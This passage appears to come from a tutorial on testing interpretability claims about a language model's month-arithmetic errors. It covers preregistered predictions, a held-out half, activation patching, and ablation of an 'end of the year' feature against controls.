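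The tester checks both labels on new sentences. For "end of the year", 100 sentences fit the label, such as "The offer closes on New Year's Eve". Another 100 are hard negatives, including "Rent is due at the end of the week", "She lives on the twelfth floor" and "It rains most in April". The feature is active on 86 of the fitting sentences and 7 of the hard negatives. The same kind of check on "lengths of time" gives slightly better results, 93 and 5. Both labels are accurate, so this check gives no reason to prefer one feature to the other.

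### The written prediction

The tester now writes down what should happen on the other half:

| Claim | Prediction | Refuting result |
|---|---|---|
| The weakness concerns months | Accuracy at least 20 points below the plain sums and 10 below the chairs | Less than 10 points below the sums, or less than 5 below the chairs |
| The right sum is present | Copying from a failed month question into an addition prompt gives the right sum in at least half of cases | Less than a quarter of cases |
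| The feature accompanies errors | Lower accuracy when it is active, with p < 0.0025 (5% divided by 20 features) | A gap of less than 10 points |
| The feature causes errors | Removing it corrects at least a quarter of the errors made while it is active, and far more than the controls do | No more corrections than with the controls |

Results between the two thresholds will count as inconclusive. The record also fixes the layer, the prompt wording, the two controls and the removal method (setting the feature to zero).

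### Results on the other half

The model answers 110 of the 216 month questions correctly (51%), compared with 134 of the chair questions (62%) and 189 of the plain sums (88%). Accuracy on the month questions is 37 points lower than on the sums and 11 points lower than on the chair questions. Both gaps meet the prediction, but the 11-point gap only just does. Its standard error is about five points if we ignore the pairing, so the true gap could be as small as two points.

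For 74 of the 106 errors on months (70%), the model gives the right sum when the tester copies the activation into an addition prompt. The tester also patches in the opposite direction, copying the correct sum from a prompt like "9 + 8 =" into the failed question. This corrects 12 of the 32 errors where the sum had seemed wrong, but only 2 of the 74 where it had seemed right. If a missing sum were the main problem, the patch should have corrected far more. To confirm that the patch works, the tester copies a different sum into 50 easy questions, and in 41 of them the answer changes to the predicted month.

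The two features now look very different:

| Feature | Exploration half: correct when active / silent | Final half: correct when active / silent |
|---|---|---|
| "Lengths of time" | 20 of 60 (33%) / 88 of 156 (56%) | 28 of 58 (48%) / 82 of 158 (52%) |
| "End of the year" | 24 of 80 (30%) / 84 of 136 (62%) | 25 of 78 (32%) / 85 of 138 (62%) |

For "lengths of time", the gap shrank from 23 points to 4, which is well within chance. The feature represents durations, but it has not been shown to be connected with the errors. A tester who had used all 432 questions for both choosing and testing would have found accuracies of 41% and 54%, a gap that is significant at the 5% level if the test is not corrected for the other features considered.

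The gap for "end of the year" is still 30 points, with p below 0.0001. Harder numbers don't explain it, because accuracy on the matching chair questions is 62% whether or not the feature was active on the month version.

That leaves the question of cause. The feature is active on 78 questions in the final half, of which the model gets 53 wrong and 25 right:

| Change to the activations | Errors corrected, of 53 | Correct answers lost, of 25 |
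|---|---|---|
| Remove "end of the year" | 24 | 2 |
| Remove an unrelated feature of similar strength | 4 | 3 |
| Add a random direction of equal length | 3 | 2 |

Removing the feature corrects 45% of the errors, far more than either control. The tester also activates the feature, at its usual strength, on the 85 questions that the model got right when the feature was inactive. The model now gets 31 of them wrong, and 26 of those wrong answers are "December". This matches the pattern without intervention, where 35 of the 53 errors were "December". With the feature removed, the model still answers correctly that December follows November, and its spelling and translation are no worse.

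### The verdict

The narrow hypothesis has passed its test. When the model gives the wrong month, it usually has the right sum. One feature with a verified label contributes to some of these errors. Removing it would raise accuracy on months from 51% to 61%, close to the 62% for chairs, so the feature may account for most of the accuracy gap between months and chairs.

The evidence gives less support to the AI system's original claim. Most of the shortfall, 26 of the 37 points, also appears with chairs, which have nothing to do with time. A more accurate description would be that the model often makes mistakes when it has to count past the end of a cycle, and that it does somewhat worse with months because of a bias towards December. The mechanism behind the general counting error has not yet been identified. The results also do not apply to ordering events, recalling what was true in a given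 year or reading eight-digit dates.

One rival explanation, a missing sum, could account for at most about 30% of the errors on months. Another, poor addition, can't explain much, because the model got 88% of the plain sums right. The questions were designed to avoid token splitting, so they give no evidence about how it affects other dates.

The new description needs its own prediction and new questions. Questions about hours would be a demanding test, because a model that struggles with every cycle should struggle with the clock. In Feucht and colleagues' real results, Llama was 97% correct on hours up to a day ahead, which already suggests that it would be too broad to claim Llama has a general problem with cycles.
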